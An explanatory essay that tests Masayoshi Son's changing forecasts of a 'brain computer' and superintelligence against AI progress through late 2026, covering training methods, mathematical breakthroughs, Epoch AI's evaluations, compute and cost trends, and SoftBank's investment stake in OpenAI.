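Computers that largely teach themselves have arrived. By late 2026 they had solved mathematical problems that experts had failed to solve for decades, but no system could match skilled people across the full range of their work. Son sets a much higher standard for artificial superintelligence (ASI), which he defines as 10,000 times as intelligent as a human.

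### The AI of 2018

Son had forecast that chips would overtake the brain in 2018. The best AI systems that year each did a narrow job. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (Silver et al., 2018) describes AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. The researchers gave it only the rules of each game. It began with random moves, played millions of games against itself, and used the results to improve a neural network that suggested moves and estimated who was winning. In 1,000 games of chess against Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs, it won 155 and lost 6.

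AlphaZero gathered its own data and worked out its own way of playing, much as Son had wanted a brain computer to do. But the researchers had to train a separate network for each game, and each network could play only that game. Generating the practice games took 5,000 specialised chips, whereas Son had compared the brain with a single chip.

Computers had more trouble with language. Devlin and colleagues (2018) reported in *BERT* that Google's new language system beat the human score on a test of finding the answer to a question in a given paragraph. They left out a test that depends on knowing what a word such as "it" refers to, on which every system entered so far had done worse than one that always gave the more common answer. In 2018, no program could hold a sensible conversation on whatever subject a person chose, or write software from a plain description.

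### Son's later forecasts

Son expected chips to have enough transistors before a machine could equal the brain. At the Barcelona trade fair in February 2017 he repeated his figures of 30 billion neurons and 2018, but according to Total Telecom (2017) he put "the birth of super intelligence" 30 years away. The Japan Times reported that he expected one chip to have the equivalent of an IQ of 10,000 within that time, a number he had also used in 2015. Forrester (2018) reported in *SoftBank: "AI will be humankind's biggest revolution"* that he called AI "the biggest revolution in human history" in August 2018. He spoke mainly about industries that AI would change and office tasks that automation could cut from 2,000 hours to two.

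An IQ of 10,000 is hard to interpret because IQ tests rank people against one another. The average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15 points, so a score of 10,000 would be 660 standard deviations above average, which no test could measure. Son probably meant only that the gap would be enormous.

Son predicted much earlier dates after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. The table lists his forecasts for superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI about as capable as people at most tasks.

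| When Son spoke | What he forecast | Year implied |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | An IQ of 10,000 in about 30 years | about 2045 |
| February 2017 | An IQ of 10,000 within 30 years | by 2047 |
| October 2023 | AGI within 10 years | by 2033 |
| October 2023 | ASI in 20 years | 2043 |
| June 2024 | AGI in three to five years | 2027 to 2029 |
| June 2024 | ASI in about 10 years | about 2034 |
| February 2025 | AGI "much earlier" than he had thought | before February 2027 |
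| June 2026 | Superintelligence "in the next two years" | by mid-2028 |
| July 2026 | A "world of superintelligence" | 2040 |

The October 2023 dates come from a speech Son gave at a SoftBank conference, which CNN (2023) covered. He said he thought he was the only person who believed AGI would come within a decade, but Taylor (2023), in *Softbank's CEO says you'll end up like a mindless goldfish*, noted that Elon Musk had warned of AI "vastly smarter" than any human as early as 2025.

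In February 2025, Son said "I now realize that AGI would come much earlier", according to BGR. A few months earlier, he had expected it in two or three years. According to Axios' *OpenAI and SoftBank partner to push AGI and agents* (2025), he said AGI would take much less than two years and would reach large Japanese companies first.

Son's forecast for 2040 concerns the size of the AI industry rather than when superintelligence will arrive. Ono (2026), in *Those who condemn AI are themselves spitting upward*, quotes him as saying that AI-related industries will account for about 20% of the world's GDP by then, which he called "the world of superintelligence". A month earlier, he had said that superintelligence itself was two years away.

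Between October 2023 and June 2026, Son brought his date for ASI forward by about 15 years. Some of this reflects real progress in AI, but he also made the target for AGI much easier. In October 2023 he said that AGI would be ten times as intelligent as all humans put together. In June 2024 he said it would be between one and ten times as intelligent as a human, according to SoftBank Group's *第44回定時株主総会* (2024), the transcript of its annual meeting. With about 8 billion people in the world, the earlier standard was billions of times higher, if intelligence can be added up that way.

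Son's definition of ASI has been steadier, but it has also changed. He told the 2024 meeting that ASI would be 10,000 times as intelligent as any genius, and that he had chosen the number himself. He added that 100 times would be enough, since people would be no match for it either way. In a letter to investors a year later, published by SoftBank Group, he defined ASI as AI that "surpasses the human brain", which is close to his 2024 definition of AGI. By June 2026 he was again using 10,000 times, according to The Standard's *Talk of a bubble is blasphemy against AI says SoftBanks Son*.

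He has also revised his account of what he used to believe. In June 2026 he said his public ten-year forecast had been deliberately cautious. According to Quartz (2026), he had privately expected superintelligence within four years. In the 2024 transcript, he says he had been modest in public about AGI, but he told shareholders he believed from the bottom of his heart that ASI was around ten years away.

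### Whether the brain computer was ASI

Son made a larger revision the same month. Son (2026), in *CEO Message*, his letter in SoftBank's annual report, wrote that the "brain computer" of 2010 "is precisely what is now called ASI". He added that the future he had described in 2010 was becoming a reality.

The two ideas have some things in common. In 2010 Son wanted brain computers to have kindness and love, and in 2026 he wrote that ASI must have wisdom and work in harmony with human morality. He also expected both to control robots. But the 2010 definition required only that a machine acquire its own data and algorithms, and set no level of ability. ASI, as described in the 2026 letter, must "far surpass human intelligence", but the description doesn't require it to teach itself. AlphaZero taught itself but could only play board games. In principle, a machine could surpass everyone even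 if people had planned every detail of its training.

Son's own statements also count against the claim. According to CNN, he said in October 2023 that AI was already "self learning, self training, and self inferencing, just like human beings". In the same speech he put ASI 20 years away, so by his account AI that teaches itself is not the same thing as ASI.

Whether the forecast has been met depends on what "brain computer" means. Today's AI comes close if the term means a machine that teaches itself, but nobody has built one if it means a machine 10,000 times as intelligent as a person.

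### How far computers teach themselves

Training a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, begins with a huge collection of text, much of it gathered from the web by programs. The model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text. After each batch of predictions, a training algorithm slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, or weights, to make the correct continuations more likely. Nobody writes rules for grammar, chemistry or programming. The model acquires whatever procedures reduce its errors, and researchers often struggle to work out what they are.

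Developers then usually add reinforcement learning. The model tries many problems, a program or another model grades the attempts, and the training algorithm strengthens whatever led to good ones. This is close to AlphaZero's method, and the model produces much of its own training data. Both halves of Son's 2010 definition therefore largely apply, since the machine gathers or produces data and forms its own procedures from it.

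People no longer have to program each procedure, but they still have to set up the learning. They choose the network's design, the sources of text, the practice problems and what counts as a good answer, and they start and stop the training.

AI is taking over some of that work too. Quartz reported that by May 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before early 2025. OpenAI's engineers used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to diagnose the model's own training runs and evaluate its test results. Son went further, saying he had learned from talks with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its engineers that "a model is designing" a future one. OpenAI would not comment on unreleased models.

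The laboratories describe their progress more cautiously. Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" for the point at which an AI system can design and develop its successor without human help. The company said it had not reached that point, but that the point could come sooner than most institutions were ready for. OpenAI reported only "early signs" in a June paper. A machine that teaches itself in this full sense had not arrived by then, although people's share of the work was falling quickly.

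### How far they surpass people

The best evidence that AI surpasses people comes from mathematics. Mathematicians had spent decades looking for the fastest way to multiply two very large matrices (grids of numbers), a basic operation in computing. For matrices with n rows and columns, they had cut the number of steps from about n^3 to about n^2.37. Maier (November 2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes an AI-generated proof that the true figure is n^2.25. Many researchers had expected n^2. A week later, an Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem, also open for decades, with a five-page counterexample, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026).

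Almost no mathematician could produce these results, so in part of mathematics AI has passed Son's 2010 threshold for "super-intelligence", which was to exceed the capability of the human brain. The results do not show that AI has passed it in general. Mathematics suits current training methods unusually well, because a computer can often check whether an answer or proof is correct.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on less tidy work, using tasks from its own research and operations. It graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees, and no model met that standard on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models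 reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

Epoch's standard is demanding, and most people would also fail it. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level when analysing a data centre. But superintelligence should surpass experts in their own jobs, and a machine 10,000 times as intelligent as a genius should easily do the work of a small research group. The test is therefore strong evidence that ASI had not arrived, by either Son's 2025 definition or his 2026 one.

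Informed people disagree about how long the rest will take. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away or more. Progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

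The two dates partly refer to different events, since AI could match the best experts years before machines did all the work. A central question is whether the gains in mathematics will carry over to work that is harder to check. Epoch's results suggest they had not fully done so by November 2026. Son's forecast of superintelligence by mid-2028 is bolder than either, and Erdil's date of 2040 is at the far end of the range Son gave in November 2010.

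### Why AI improved so quickly

Son expected progress to come from putting more transistors on each chip, but this accounts for a small part of the growth in the computing power behind AI. Epoch AI's *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year* (Sevilla and Roldán, 2024) found that the number of operations used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. At the lower rate, that is about a 270-million-fold increase over 14 years. Over the same period, the transistor count of a leading chip rose about 70-fold, from Son's 3 billion to the 208 billion of Nvidia's Blackwell. The remaining factor of nearly 4 million came from using many more chips at once, running them for longer, and designing them to do more of the arithmetic that AI needs.

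Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second, which is roughly the speed Carlsmith thought was probably enough to match the brain. One H100 would still need more than 600 years to train GPT-4. OpenAI did it in months by using thousands of chips together.

Better learning algorithms let computers achieve more with the same computing power. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the transformer, a network design that can process all the words of a training text at once instead of one after another. This suits chips that do many calculations in parallel, and nearly all leading language models have since used some form of the transformer. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given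 level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a range of five to 14 months. Even halving every 14 months is faster than Moore's law.

Training data grew too. Google trained BERT on 3.3 billion words in 2018. Six years later Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), several thousand times as much text.

More recently, costs have fallen even faster. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost four hundredths of a cent, a 750-fold fall. The number of transistors on a chip grows by only about half in 18 months at the pace implied by Son's forecast for 2018.

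### Son's stake in the forecast

Son has used the forecast to decide where SoftBank invests. In 2016 the company bought Arm, a British designer of processors. In an interview with GamesBeat, *SoftBank CEO Masayoshi Son explains why a $100 billion fund isn't enough*, he called the coming of a superintelligence his biggest long-term thesis. In Barcelona in 2017 he predicted that chips would pass the brain's neuron count the next year, and said "This is why I spent $32 billion to acquire ARM", according to Fortune's *SoftBank Predicts Big Things for ARM's Internet of Things Business* (2017). He told shareholders that Arm's value had grown from ¥3.3 trillion to ¥24 trillion by June 2024. SoftBank then invested heavily in OpenAI. A last instalment of $10 billion on 1 October 2026, funded by bonds, brought its total to $64.6 billion for about 13% of the company, according to 每经网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元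 持股比例约13%* (2026). *OpenAI Is SoftBank's Investment, Customer and Collateral. What Could Go Wrong?* (Singh, 2026) reports that SoftBank valued the holding at $99.6 billion and had taken out a $10 billion loan with safeguards tied to the shares. Son may well believe his forecasts, since he made the first long before he had money in AI. But SoftBank now gains when investors believe them too, so his statements about OpenAI's unreleased models are weak evidence of how near superintelligence is.

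Three days after the last payment, Son gave an unusual warning at an event in Kyoto, saying that superintelligence in the wrong hands could be "super dangerous" (Constantin, 2026, *SoftBank's Masayoshi Son says superintelligence in the wrong hands could be "super dangerous"*). He said that powerful AI models were a greater threat than conflicts among people, and that countries had no room left to oppose one another and should build trust and cooperate (卜, *一向力挺AI的孙正义突然警告：超级智能可能“极其危险”*). The warning followed months of disturbing security failures involving AI models. In his letter of June 2025, Son had mentioned the risk of an AI without empathy but did not believe that AI would be "that foolish". In Kyoto he focused on the people who might control it. He did not suggest slowing down, and he repeated his forecast for 2040, adding that it was "only the beginning".
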